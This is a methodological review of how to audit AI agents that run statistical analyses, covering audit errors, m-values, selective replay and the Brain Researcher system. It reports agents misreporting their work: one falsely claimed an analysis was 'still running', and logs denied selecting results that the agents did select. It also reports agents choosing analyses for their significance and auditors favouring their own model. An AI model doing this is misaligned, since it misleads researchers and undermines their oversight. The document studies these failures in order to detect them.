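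A list built from the code depends on the model that builds it. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the grouping step ten times on identical inputs, the number of forks ranged from about 281 to 317. Agreement between the groupings was 0.62, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. The common forks were much more stable, and all 40 forks that more than ten analyses reached in one full run of the system reappeared in a second run.

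Three authors also labelled samples by hand. When they judged whether two options were the same, they agreed about as often as two runs of the system did. But they found forks that combined separate decisions, such as which variables enter a model and how the analyst transforms them. Since the system tends to keep options separate when it is unclear whether they are the same, the count of 317 is probably too high.

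An open search is better for discovering unexpected habits, and it is affordable at $804 for 223 analyses, or about $3.60 each. A fixed list is better for measuring a departure from convention, because the human and agent shares must refer to the same options. An auditor could search a sample of runs first, add the common forks to a fixed list, and then use that list to classify every run.

### Mistakes by AI auditors

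Work that looks thorough can mislead an AI auditor. *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on the analysis of microscope images, describes three runs that an AI judge rated as procedurally sound, with scores of 0.71 to 0.87. All three scored at or near zero against the correct results. In one, the agent wrote a complete 211-line program, announced that the analysis was "still running across all 96 wells" and ended its turn. Nothing was running, and the agent never produced the required table. Checking for the file would have revealed that it was missing.

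In fewer than 1% of the analyses in Bertran and colleagues' experiment, the agent confused the direction of the effect, for example by reporting support for the hypothesis when the estimate pointed the other way. The AI auditor did not catch these errors consistently, so the researchers wrote a simple rule to catch them by comparing the sign of each estimate with the hypothesis. When an ordinary program can do a check, using one is more reliable than asking a model to read the transcript.

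The auditor may also favour work by its own model. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites evidence that AI judges prefer their own output even when there is a correct answer to check it against. Bertran and colleagues' auditor ran on Sonnet 4.5 and rejected fewer of Sonnet 4.5's analyses than of any other model's. That could be favouritism, or Sonnet may have done better work. Auditing the same runs with a different company's model would help show which.

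Researchers sometimes correct for an auditor's mistakes by testing it on analyses that experts have labelled. Suppose it passes a share *a* of sound analyses and a share *b* of flawed ones. If it passes a share *q* of all runs, the share that are really sound is

(*q* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

With *q* = 0.67, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3, about 62% of the runs are sound. But if another agent's flaws are harder to see and the auditor passes half of its flawed runs, the same 67% pass rate means that only about 43% are sound. These error rates are invented, but *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) explains why they can differ between agents. A judge's mistakes may depend on the length of the run, the number of commands, or the kind of failure, and different agents produce different runs. Having experts check a random sample of each agent's runs is therefore safer than using one set of error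 rates for all agents.

### Why a valid analysis can still depart

Even a perfect audit for validity would miss many departures. The table shows what three checks would find in the wage analysis. The researcher asked for no trimming, and her field clusters by town.

| Agent's choice | Is it valid? | Does it follow the instructions? | Is it usual in the field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the refusal code 999999 as a wage | no | not covered | no |
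| Deletes the top and bottom 1% of wages | yes | no | fairly common |
| Clusters by region | yes, with reservations | not covered | no |
| Clusters by town | yes | not covered | yes |

Bertran and colleagues' auditor mainly addressed the first question. It also checked whether the agent had estimated the quantity specified in the task, which is a kind of instruction, but it had no record of what researchers usually do. A stricter auditor would still have no information that this researcher objects to trimming, and it might reject minority methods that are sound.

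To check whether an analysis followed the researcher's preferences, an auditor needs the researcher's instructions and the code. The auditor can then look for the lines of code that follow or violate each instruction. In the eye-disease study, the agent was instructed in the plan to omit the injection count from the regression. An auditor with the plan could have checked the regression for that variable. Without the plan, the count would have looked like an ordinary control variable.

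To check whether an agent follows a field's conventions, an auditor needs to know how often researchers in the field choose each option and how often the agent chooses it over repeated runs.

Some choices have to be judged by someone who knows the subject. Gao and Xiao suggest that journals use AI to confirm that a paper's main estimates can be reproduced, then give referees a short list of the choices that change the conclusion. The paper's authors could explain why an alternative does not suit their setting, or accept that their conclusion depends on the choice. The referees and authors would still decide which options are appropriate. Gao and Xiao also warn that journals can't simply send unpublished data and manuscripts to a commercial AI system, so some of the analyses that most need an audit may have to wait until there is a secure way to run one.

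## Testing for selection by rerunning the agent

The full log of an agent's run shows every specification it fitted, but not what it would have reported if the results had been different. A researcher can test this by resetting the agent and running it again from the same prompt, which is impossible with a human analyst. Two tests from 2026 rely on such reruns. The m-value measures how unusual the reported result is compared with other analyses of the same data, collected from many agent runs. Selective replay keeps the prompt the same but changes the data, to test whether the agent picks its analysis more often when the result looks favourable.

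### The m-value

Miao and colleagues introduced the m-value, the probability that another analysis path on the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. A p-value is instead defined over hypothetical new data, with the analysis held fixed.

Let *D* be the observed data and *T*(*D*, *A*) the number that path *A* produces from them, such as a z-statistic. Let Π be a probability distribution over the defensible paths an analyst might take. For a reported value *t*₀,

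*m* = 2 × min{Pr[*T*(*D*, *A*) ≤ *t*₀], Pr[*T*(*D*, *A*) ≥ *t*₀]},

where *A* is a random path from Π. Doubling the smaller tail puts the m-value on the same scale as a two-sided p-value.

In practice, the calculation is a matter of counting. Suppose 20 agents analyse the wage data, all cluster by town, and their z-statistics are

−0.9, −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 2.5, 2.8.

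Another agent reports the 4% wage gain with a standard error of 0.015, having treated all the workers as unrelated. Its z-statistic is 0.04 / 0.015 = 2.67. One of the 20 results is higher and 19 are lower, so

*m* = 2 × min(19/20, 1/20) = 0.10.

With the clustered standard error of 0.026, the z-statistic would be 1.54. Seven results are higher, so the m-value would be 2 × 7/20 = 0.70. The result is therefore unusual only in its apparent precision, not in the size of the estimated gain.

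Twenty paths are too few for a real test, because the smallest m-value above zero is 0.10. If the paths are independent, the standard error of an estimated m-value is about √(*m*(2 − *m*)/*K*), where *K* is the number of paths. For an estimate of 0.10 from twenty paths, the standard error is √(0.10 × 1.90 / 20) ≈ 0.10, about as large as the estimate.

### The Agentic Bootstrap

Human analysts rarely record every model they try, so Π is usually unknown. Miao and colleagues estimate it with agents. They call their method the Agentic Bootstrap, after the bootstrap, a standard way to measure uncertainty by resampling data.

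For the immigration question, the researchers used 60 runs of Claude Code, the 40 with opposed beliefs described earlier and 20 with no stated belief. Each run logged 100 specifications, with the code, the result and the agent's reasons. They dropped any specification without a usable estimate and standard error, and an AI reviewer then removed those with serious errors. Of about 6,000 specifications, 4,392 remained. Each has the same weight in the reference set, whether the agent tried it once in the first round or chose it as its headline finding. The set cost about $100 and can be reused for every claim about the same question and data.

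The 4,392 specifications are not independent, because each agent built on its own earlier models. For an m-value of 0.05, the formula above gives a standard error of 0.005 if all 4,392 count as separate draws and 0.04 if only the 60 runs do. Miao and colleagues therefore resampled whole runs when they calculated uncertainty.

The middle 95% of the agents' z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly negative effect or a clearly positive one. Measured as effect sizes, this range was 0.040 wide, while the average confidence interval of a single analysis was 0.014 wide. The choice of analysis therefore seems to add more uncertainty than sampling does. This comparison somewhat overstates the role of method, because analyses that use different countries or years also use partly different data.

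Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications from the 42 human teams with a recorded pro- or anti-immigration leaning. If these had been random draws from the reference set, about 45 (5%) would have had an m-value below 0.05 and about 9 (1%) below 0.01. The actual counts were about 121 (13.5%) and 16 (1.8%). The excess below 0.01 is weak evidence because teams contributed 21 specifications on average, so a single team could account for the extra seven.

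The excess was larger among statistically significant results. The m-value was below 0.05 for 40% of the significant human specifications, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant specifications. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams.

### Whose analyses make up the reference set

That interpretation assumes the agents' analyses represent what the human teams could have reported. But a team's result can also fall in the tail because the team used a method that agents rarely choose. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model absent from the agents' set, so some of the excess may reflect different defaults rather than selection.

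The agents' defaults also determine which results count as extreme. Because 71% of their estimates were negative, a negative result needed a z-statistic below −5.3 to get an m-value under 0.05, while a positive result only needed one above 2.9. Measuring immigration by flow tends to give positive estimates, so both thresholds would have been higher if the agents had used flow more often. That preference would not be evidence that flow is the better measure.

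A default that all the agents share can hide a departure completely. Suppose the 20 reference agents in the wage example had all treated workers as unrelated, and the reviewer had not noticed. Their z-statistics would be about 1.73 times as large, seven of them would exceed 2.67, and the m-value of the unclustered report would rise from 0.10 to 0.70. An AI reviewer should catch this error but may not always. One human result with a z-statistic of −12.2 had an m-value of 0.03, which means about 1.5% of the agents' specifications, or 66, had z-statistics at least as negative. It is hard to get z-statistics that large from 46 countries with sound standard errors, so the review probably passed some analyses it should have rejected.

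The reverse can happen too. The GPT-5.2 agents in the finance study all fitted a trend, unlike most human teams. A team that followed the human majority could therefore get a small m-value against a reference set made from those agents.

As a check, Miao and colleagues rebuilt the immigration reference set with Codex running GPT-5.4. The two sets agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93% of the human specifications. If each had flagged 13.5% of the specifications at random, they would have agreed on about 77%, so the agreement is higher than chance would produce. However, both sets came from language models given the same instructions, including a list of seven kinds of choice to vary. *ForkSCOPE* points out that the list prescribes much of the space the agents explore. Their agreement therefore can't rule out a default that both models share.

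Gunsilius and colleagues add that the m-value depends on which beliefs the researcher assigns. Adding an "extremely anti-immigration" description would put more negative estimates in the reference set, so a negative result from the same data would go from looking extreme to looking ordinary. Assigned beliefs may also no longer change the estimates much, since they did not sway the two newer models the three economists tried. A reference set from newer models could therefore be narrower, and more human results would count as extreme.

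One possible remedy is to weight the agents' specifications so that each option appears as often as it does among human teams, using option shares like those from the finance study. This would need human data, which exist for only a few questions, and it can't help with options that agents never choose, because a weighted count of zero is still zero. Without such a correction, a small m-value shows that a result is unusual among the analyses these particular agents produce. That is a good reason to ask how the analyst arrived at the result, but it doesn't prove selection or error.

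### Correcting a p-value for selection

A result can look ordinary and still be the best of many attempts, and the m-value does not detect this. Selective replay, which Gunsilius and colleagues proposed in November 2026, measures this selection directly.

They define an analysis as a statistical model together with a null hypothesis, the claim under test, which is usually that an effect is zero. Suppose the null hypothesis is true, the p-value calculation is sound and the researcher fixed the analysis in advance. Then the chance of a p-value of *u* or less is exactly *u*. This no longer holds if the agent chose the analysis after looking at the data. Let *S* be the event that the agent selects this analysis. By Bayes' rule,

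Pr(*p* ≤ *u* | *S*) = Pr(*p* ≤ *u*) × Pr(*S* | *p* ≤ *u*) / Pr(*S*).

The first factor on the right is *u*. The rest is the selection multiplier,

λ(*u*) = Pr(*S* | *p* ≤ *u*) / Pr(*S*),

which is how much more often the agent picks the analysis when its p-value is *u* or less than it picks it overall. The left-hand side is the chance of a result this strong, given a true null hypothesis and given that the agent picked this analysis. A p-value for a selected analysis should measure exactly this, so

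corrected p-value = *p* × λ(*p*).

Suppose an agent reports *p* = 0.03, and it would pick the same analysis in 20% of datasets where that analysis gives a p-value of 0.03 or less and in 10% of all datasets. The multiplier is 20% / 10% = 2, so the corrected p-value is 0.06, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. If the agent picked the analysis equally often whatever the result, the multiplier would be 1 and the p-value would stay at 0.03. If it picked the analysis only when the p-value was 0.03 or less, the multiplier would be 1/0.03, about 33, and the corrected p-value would be 1.

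Even a mild preference for low *p*-values raises the false positive rate. An agent that picks an analysis with probability 1 − *p* still picks one with *p* = 0.5 half the time, but among the analyses it picks, a test at the 5% level gives false positives 9.75% of the time.

### Replaying the agent

Estimating the multiplier requires many datasets that resemble the original. Gunsilius and colleagues obtain them by taking random subsamples:

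1. The researcher keeps the agent's final code and asks the agent to state its model and null hypothesis.
2. Software draws subsamples of the data, such as 150 of the 410 restaurants, without using any restaurant twice in the same subsample.
3. The software runs the original code on each subsample. It separates the favourable subsamples, where the p-value is at or below the reported one, from the rest.
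4. Fresh copies of the agent receive the original prompt and one subsample each, and do the whole analysis from the start.
5. Each copy describes its own analysis and then judges whether it matches the original one.

If *a*₁ is the share of matches on favourable subsamples and *a*₀ the share on the others, then

corrected p-value = *ua*₁ / (*ua*₁ + (1 − *u*)*a*₀),

where *u* is the reported p-value. For *u* = 0.03, with 200 matches in 1,000 favourable subsamples and 97 in 1,000 others, this is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.094) = 0.06.

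The subsamples have to look like genuine data, because an agent can react to anything in its files. Repeated rows might change its behaviour, so the software doesn't reuse any unit. In early trials, agents noticed that the sample size in the codebook didn't match the data and spent part of their analysis on the discrepancy, so the researchers edited the codebooks as well.

The subsamples also have to be small. The original dataset is not a typical one, since something in it led the agent to this analysis, and a small subsample retains less of whatever that was. Gunsilius and colleagues prove that the chance of selecting the analysis on such a subsample differs from the chance on fresh data of the same size by at most

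√((*k* / 2*n*) × ln(1/ρ)),

where *k* is the size of the subsample, *n* the size of the full dataset and ρ the probability that the agent selects the analysis. With ρ = 0.1, the limit is 0.34 for subsamples of a tenth of the data and 0.65 for 150 of 410 restaurants. These are worst cases, and the limit shrinks to zero as the data grow. But at realistic sizes the proof guarantees little, so the simulations are the better evidence that the method works.

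### Tests on data with no effects

The main simulation was an invented trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The agent was told that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" and was free to explore outcomes and subgroups. Across 100 such datasets, GPT-6-Luna reported a significant finding 98% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 54%. A test fixed in advance would give a significant result about 5% of the time.

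Gunsilius and colleagues reran GPT-6-Luna 640 times for each dataset. They counted a finding as significant only if the upper 95% confidence limit of its corrected p-value was below 0.05. The share of significant findings fell from 98.0% to 5.1%. The agent picked its original analysis again in 10.1% of favourable subsamples but only 0.3% of the others. The median multiplier was 19.

They also used data from three published studies. In two, they shuffled who had received the treatment, and in the third they invented a treatment that nobody had received, so the true effects were again zero. Replay reduced significant findings from 97.1% to 5.9% of 102 datasets. They also ran a simpler simulation with a known selection rule, for which the exact correction can be calculated. Replay led to the same decision as the exact correction in 96% of cases with 25 replays per group and in 99.8% with 1,000.

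The 5.1% false-positive rate is based on 5 of 99 datasets, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The rate is also low partly because, in 19 of the 99 datasets, none of the 640 replays matched the original analysis. The method can't estimate a multiplier in those cases, so it counts the finding as not significant.

The corrected test also misses some real effects. When the simulated programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance detected the effect in 79% of datasets, while the corrected test found a significant result in 49.5%. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. Some of the loss comes from the agent's choice of finding. In 12 of the 99 datasets with the smaller effect, it reported an outcome that the programme had not changed.

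### Minimum wages and immigration

The 3,000 restaurant runs described earlier were replays of this kind. GPT-6-Luna had reported a gain of 2.97 employees per restaurant with a p-value of 0.025. It picked the same analysis in 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, which gives a multiplier of 1.72 and a corrected p-value of 0.043. The upper confidence limit on that p-value was 0.052, so the finding narrowly failed the stricter test. The agents chose each measure of employment at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result as when it did not.

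Stronger OpenAI models behaved much the same. GPT-6.1-Terra had a multiplier of 1.79 and GPT-6.1-Sol 1.98, and both corrected p-values were just above 0.05. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.00. It picked the same analysis in about 90% of subsamples whether or not the result was favourable, and in 97% of replays it did not lead with the most compelling finding. Its multiplier was still only 1.01 when the researchers disguised the data, so it probably wasn't just following Card and Krueger's published analysis, although it named their study in 19% of replays. But the same model reported significant findings on 74% of the datasets with no effects, so its restraint with the restaurant data does not extend to all data.

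For immigration, the prompt came from a fictional researcher who worked with pro-immigration groups and wanted "the most compelling finding" for a policy roundtable. GPT-6-Luna fitted the same regression to six survey questions and found a negative estimate for each. It chose support for the unemployed because that estimate was the clearest. A 10-point higher immigrant share went with 4.6 points less support on a 100-point scale (*p* = 0.012). The replays suggest that the results influenced its choice, although its log called the other regressions a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". On subsamples of 16 of the 46 countries, it picked this analysis in 79 of 500 favourable cases and 32 of 500 others. The resulting multiplier of 2.42 gave a corrected p-value of 0.030, which was still significant.

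The two tests give different results for this finding. Gunsilius and colleagues collected 811 analyses from 60 further runs with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral prompts, and calculated an m-value of 0.23. By that measure, the finding is unremarkable, because many agents found something similar. Yet the agent was more than twice as likely to choose it when it looked favourable. These results are compatible because an agent can select on significance among analyses that all give similar answers.

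A further experiment shows that the multiplier does not simply count attempts. The researchers gave agents a menu of 108 immigration regressions and a rule for choosing one, and each rule led to the same regression on the full data, with a p-value of 0.026:

| Rule | Multiplier | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Always report the regression named in advance | 1.00 | 0.026 |
| Report the most negative of the 108 | 1.38 | 0.035 |
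| Report the named regression if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 14.31 | 0.366 |

Searching all 108 regressions barely changed the p-value, probably because the regressions are similar. When one gives a favourable result, the others usually do too, so a favourable result does little to raise that particular regression's chance of being selected. Under the last rule, however, the choice depends directly on whether the named regression is significant.

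### Why agents' own corrections fail

Agents often adjust for multiple tests without being asked. The usual methods, Bonferroni and Holm, multiply the smallest p-value by the number of tests. They work if the analyst fixes the list of tests before seeing the data and includes every analysis that might end up in the report. An agent counts only the tests it ran, even though it would have run different ones on other data.

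For the restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications, and correcting for them raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, it counted between 6 and 194. At least a quarter of its replays chose an analysis that was not among the original 26, so the list was too short to be valid. But a valid list would have left no evidence for the finding, because correcting for 38 tests is enough to raise a p-value of 0.027 to 1. Selective replay gave a p-value of 0.053 because it corrects only for how much the agent's choice of this analysis depended on the result.

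Agents also apply their corrections inconsistently, and readers may not notice them. The next table covers the simulated trials' significant findings, all of which were false.

| Agent | Median number of tests stated | Findings the agent corrected | Corrected p-value in the report's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 90 | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 312 | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 342 | 100% | 7% |
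| Claude Opus 5.5 | 378 | 96% | 10% |

The agents never returned the corrected p-value for their headline finding. The corrections can still help a careful reader. More than half of the Claude models' reports included a caveat in the opening that the finding failed a correction or could be due to chance, compared with only 1% of GPT-6-Luna's.

Correcting for a long list of tests can also discard real effects. In 49 simulated datasets with a real effect on employment, GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis each time. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 runs and made no correction in the other nine. Thirty of the 49 findings stayed significant under the agent's own choice of correction, compared with 39 after a correction for how the agent selects that analysis. When the evidence was nearly the same, whether a finding was significant depended on whether the agent happened to correct.

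### What selective replay assumes and costs

The method requires a prompt that does not depend on the data. If the researcher reads a first result and asks for another specification, she has done part of the selection herself, and rerunning the agent can't reproduce it. This rules out many real sessions, including conversations like those in the farm trial. The language model, software and settings also have to stay the same, so a researcher may be unable to test an old finding once a company has withdrawn the model.

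The test requires the agent to select analyses in the same way at different sample sizes. In the full wage data, for example, the agent might choose a rival analysis because it gives a clear result, but in a tenth of the data noise might hide that result. The subsamples could then give too small a multiplier and too low a corrected p-value, and more replays would not help. The agent must also pick the analysis being tested often enough to measure, which is less likely with a very open request because the agent may choose something different each time.

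The original p-value has to be valid as well. Subsamples of 16 countries are small for the usual clustered standard errors, so the corrected immigration result is probably less certain than its confidence limits suggest, since those limits reflect only the finite number of replays. The method also needs independent units to sample, such as people, restaurants or whole towns, so it can't be used for time series like those in the finance task.

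Finally, the agent must describe its analysis accurately and judge matches correctly, which Gunsilius and colleagues call the "trust your agent" assumption. As earlier sections described, agents' reports sometimes contradict their code, which gives reason to doubt this assumption. For the restaurant data, a stronger model judged the matches, but it still relied on the agents' descriptions.

Matching also leaves out how the agent calculates standard errors. Suppose the agent in the wage example runs the regression with and without clustering and keeps whichever result looks better. Both versions count as the same analysis, so the multiplier could be 1. The correction would then leave the unclustered p-value at 0.008, although clustering gives about 0.13.

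Replays are the main expense. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as its code took to run. The software therefore runs the code on many subsamples first and replays the agent only on those it needs. Using a small pilot to divide the replays between the two groups reduced the number needed by a factor of three to five. The applications still used between 240 and 3,000 replays per finding, which would cost about $400 to $5,000 at $1.68 each, the price of a run in Miao and colleagues' experiment. The actual price depends on the model and task. Each new finding also needs new replays, whereas one m-value reference set can be used for every finding on the same question.

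### Departures the tests can miss

A high multiplier shows that the agent's choice depended on the result, and a small m-value shows that the result is unusual among the reference analyses. Neither shows by itself that the agent broke a convention or ignored a stated preference. In the wage analysis, the tests would respond as follows:

| Agent's behaviour | m-value | Selection multiplier |
|---|---|---|
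| Deletes the top and bottom 1% of wages in every run | small only if this makes the result unusual | about 1 |
| Clusters by region in every run | small only if this makes the result unusual | about 1 |
| Chooses between two usual samples by their p-values | may be large | above 1 |

The first agent disobeys the researcher every time, but it does so regardless of the result, so the multiplier stays near 1. The third agent follows her instructions and uses only common options, but its p-value still needs correcting.

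The replays can still help find departures, because they record what the agent does many times under one prompt. A researcher could search the code from each replay for trimming, and compare the share of replays in which the agent clusters standard errors by region with the share of researchers who do so. She would need to confirm any pattern with a few runs on the full data, since an agent that sees only a few towns may have good reason to calculate standard errors differently.

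## Showing the agent's choices and letting the researcher change them

Audits and reruns find departures after the agent has finished. A researcher would usually prefer to see a choice, and know who made it, while it is still easy to change. Most methods for showing her these choices, whether before, during or after an analysis, are untested proposals. Existing tests mostly measure the software, for example whether an agent picks a suitable tool, and rarely measure whether researchers end up with the analysis they wanted.

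### Asking first and arguing both sides

In the farm trial, agents with hidden leanings determined most of the analytical choices. Herdağdelen and colleagues then suggested that an agent could ask for the researcher's view before giving its own, or make the best case for each option. They did not test either idea in the trial.

Asking first is meant to counter anchoring, the tendency of later judgements to stay close to the first proposal. KIberblick points out that the agent often sets this anchor before the user has any view, and advises people to write down which way they lean before prompting it.

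The trial's results give a rough idea of how much this would help. Among participants who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed and about 7% when it agreed. If everyone took a side first and then switched at those rates, and the agent still leaned at random, the share who ended up with the agent's option would be

½ × 0.93 + ½ × 0.60 ≈ 0.77,

compared with 0.86 in the trial. The effect of the lean would fall from 72 percentage points to 53, so most of the agent's influence would remain. The true figure could be higher or lower. The switching rates come from few cases, and people who volunteer a view probably hold it more firmly than people who give one because software asked. On the other hand, writing a view down may make people stick to it.

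Asking first also leaves a record of what the participant preferred. If she had written "yield per hectare" and the analysis used yield relative to cost, a reader could see that she changed her mind after hearing from the agent. "I have no view" has to be an acceptable answer, or participants will state preferences they don't hold.

Presenting both sides addresses a different problem. The researchers, quoted in KIberblick, attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". But an agent that presents both options may still write a better case for the one it prefers by default, or put it first. A new trial could keep the coin flips, require the agent to argue for both options, and measure how much the 72-point effect shrinks.

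Turner thinks a carefully written AGENTS.md file, a project file like CLAUDE.md, could already make an agent state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently, but he reports no test of this. In McMillan's experiment, Claude Code often ignored a much simpler instruction in such a file, so an agent would probably skip some of these explanations.

The two designs seem to suit different choices. Asking the researcher first suits choices about values, such as whether farmers' costs count towards productivity. But she may have no opinion about difference-in-differences until she has read the reasons, so for that choice she needs to see the arguments on both sides.

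### A choice sheet for the wage analysis

A choice sheet is a table that lists the forks in an analysis, the option taken at each, who chose it and the main alternative. Suppose the agent writes one for the wage analysis before fitting any model, and that 300 workers earned nothing in the follow-up year. Five of its rows might be:

| Fork | Option taken | Source | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of wages | logarithms | researcher | currency |
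| Outliers | keep all wages as recorded | researcher | cap at the 1st and 99th percentiles |
| Standard errors | clustered by town | field | clustered by region |
| Workers with no earnings | drop them | agent default | keep them and analyse wages in currency |
| Control variables | age and schooling | agent default | add occupation |

The fourth row is probably the most useful to her because it shows that her instruction to use logarithms would remove 300 people from the analysis. She may not have foreseen this, and she can now change the first row. The second row lets her decide whether "no trimming" permits capping.

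In the source column, an agent could label its own habit "standard in the field", so an entry of "field" should cite a written standard or a count of how many researchers make that choice. If the researcher approves the agent's choice of control variables, the entry should become "agent default, approved" rather than "researcher", because the farm trial showed that approval is weak evidence of what someone would have chosen alone.

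A sheet written before the analysis records only what the agent intends. In the eye-disease study, the agent's code included an injection count that the plan had excluded. The software should therefore rebuild the sheet from the finished code and highlight any row that has changed.

The interview in *ForkSCOPE*, the system that maps choices across many analyses, suggests a better way to record what the researcher said. The interview covers the analyses to be mapped, the field's conventions and vocabulary, and the research questions. It then presents choices of method on cards that explain their consequences, and logs each answer as decided, defaulted or unknown. The cards concern ForkSCOPE's own settings, such as how many analyses must share an option before it counts as recurring, so the interview does not yet guide an analysis agent.

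The same labels would suit the wage sheet, though. The choice to use logarithms would be "decided". If the researcher tells the agent to use its judgement about control variables, that choice is "defaulted". If she can't say whether people without earnings belong in the analysis, that choice is "unknown", and the agent should ask again or report both versions. When a prompt doesn't mention a choice, the agent can't tell whether the researcher has no preference or doesn't know the answer.

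### Fixing the target and the decision rule

A researcher can also reduce the agent's freedom by stating exactly what she wants to estimate. In Yang's throat-cancer task, this weakened the influence of the labels. The original prompt had already described the doctor's visits and medication as measured during follow-up, but the agents did not reliably infer the right method from that fact. This is a reason to state the purpose of an analysis even when the data description seems to imply it.

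A decision rule for the wage analysis could use the main specification's estimate and its 95% confidence interval, with standard errors clustered by town:

- supported if the whole interval is above zero
- not supported if the whole interval is below 3%, taken here as the smallest gain that would justify the programme
- inconclusive otherwise

If an interval met both of the first two conditions, the gain would be real but too small to matter, so the researcher should also say which verdict applies in that case. With an estimate of 0.04 and a clustered standard error of 0.026, the interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.09. It includes both zero and gains well above 3%, so the verdict is "inconclusive".

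Claude Code sometimes relaxed its own rules in the immigration task, so a short program should apply the rule to the saved estimate and check that the estimate comes from the specification named in advance. The agent can still discuss the result, but it can't change the program's verdict.

### Brain Researcher

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents Brain Researcher, a neuroimaging system that enforces such rules throughout an analysis. Neuroimaging analysts have many defensible options. In an earlier study, 70 teams analysed the same brain scans, and no two used the same workflow.

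The researcher specifies the question, the allowed analyses, the required checks and how far any claim may go. For an analysis planned this way, the system can record these decisions on a commitment card before anything runs. It seals the card with a content hash, a code calculated from the card's text, so that later edits can be detected. Before each command runs, a rule checker compares it with a description of the tool's permitted inputs and settings. Afterwards, a review produces a claim card that lists the claim, its scope and the checks it passed or failed.

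Suppose a researcher asks whether two groups differ in functional connectivity, which describes how closely activity in different brain regions is related. The commitment card names the participants, the groups and the estimator. The checks include one for redundant variables in the model and one for information leaking from the training data into the test data. If the groups differ under only some of the admissible specifications, the system records the claim as qualified and attaches the conditions under which it holds. A claim can also be accepted, revised, blocked, rejected or deferred.

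A study of schizophrenia shows why a researcher needs to see which analysis choices support a claim. It hypothesised that patients and healthy people differ more in connections between brain domains than in connections within them. Across a multiverse of 480 specifications, this claim depended on 24 distinct comparisons, and 12 supported it. All the comparisons that used Pearson or Spearman correlations supported the claim, and none of those that used partial correlation or mutual information did. The choice of connectivity measure therefore determined the result, and a researcher who saw only "50% support" would not have known this.

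The system was stricter in two other studies. In one on cocaine use, it rejected five planned associations between brain connectivity and behaviour. It then searched 70 further combinations, found no effect that survived correction for multiple tests, and did not let the search count as a confirmatory result. In a comparison of brain-imaging results across cultures, it blocked a claim partly because each group had only six to eight entries, below the recommended minimum of 17.

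Brain Researcher rejects a claim in such an audit only when no identifiable family of specifications supports it. It labeled another schizophrenia hypothesis "qualified" even though only 18.8% of specifications supported it. A large enough multiverse will probably contain some family that supports almost any claim, so readers need the conditions as well as the label.

### What the tests of Brain Researcher measured

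Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 60 tasks, with and without the system. With it, the share of first actions that picked a correct tool or route rose from 23.3% to 93.6%, and a score for whether the proposed route was complete enough to run rose from 47.4% to 76.1%. On 50 separate questions, the share of claims with a source that judges could find and that supported the claim rose from 4.6% to 22.0%. Nearly four in five claims still failed, and most of the failures that the judges classified cited a real but off-topic source.

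The tool-selection result may overstate how well Brain Researcher selects tools, because a co-author helped write the reference answers, which may share vocabulary with the system's list of tools. The models without Brain Researcher lacked its list, database and rules all at once, so the comparison does not show which of these helped. Above all, the test measured whether an agent can find an accepted tool, not whether the analysis matched a particular researcher's preferences.

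The schizophrenia study also exposed a failure in the automated review. After a server fault, a general-purpose coding agent took over and counted every significant result as support for the hypothesis, even when the effect went in the wrong direction. This raised apparent support to nearly 100%, but the review did not flag the error. A person found it by inspecting the code, the outputs and a plot of the specifications. The team then added a check that the effect's direction matches the hypothesis, and a warning for when a general-purpose agent takes over.

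In a later test on 60 prepared cases, the review accepted none of the 16 invalid ones. With so few invalid cases, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of accepting them still extends to about 3/16, or 19%. The team also assembled the cases after adding the new check, so the test is weak evidence of how the review would handle errors that nobody has thought of yet.

When a researcher changes their mind, Brain Researcher starts a new analysis instead of overwriting the old one. In one project, it searched 116 candidate methods for predicting cognitive ability from brain connectivity, and the best reached a correlation of 0.487. The researcher then froze a related method, which reached a median correlation of 0.332 when retested on repeated splits of the same participants, compared with 0.235 for a published procedure. The drop from 0.487 shows why a result found by searching should be recorded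 separately from one tested afterwards, although the drop can't be attributed to selection alone because the methods differed. Likewise, if the wage researcher decides to control for occupation after seeing the first estimate, the record should keep both versions and show which came first.

The three studies with collaborators did not test the sealed commitment cards, because the collaborators had stated their hypotheses in their own protocols. Chen and colleagues also did not measure running time or how much work the system creates for researchers.

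### Who decides which conventions become rules

Conventions enter Brain Researcher in several ways. Its tool list consists of established software, with permitted settings for each program. Its database links published findings to tasks, brain regions, datasets and methods, so well-studied approaches have more evidence behind them. Some checks use thresholds from methodological research, such as the minimum of 17 entries, while others, such as the check on direction, were added because somebody made a mistake. The researcher decides what is admissible in her own study, and outsiders can suggest corrections to the database, but the developers and the published literature have already shaped the system she works in. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour familiar questions over negative results, under-resourced populations and unusual research designs.

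Enforcing a convention can do harm if the convention is poor. In the finance study, a system that enforced majority practice would have blocked the trend regressions that avoided impossible declines. In the eye-disease study, the published reference analysis did not cluster by patient, so a rule copied from it would have repeated the omission in every later analysis. Enforcement also hides evidence that could change the rule, because researchers never see what the blocked analyses would have found.

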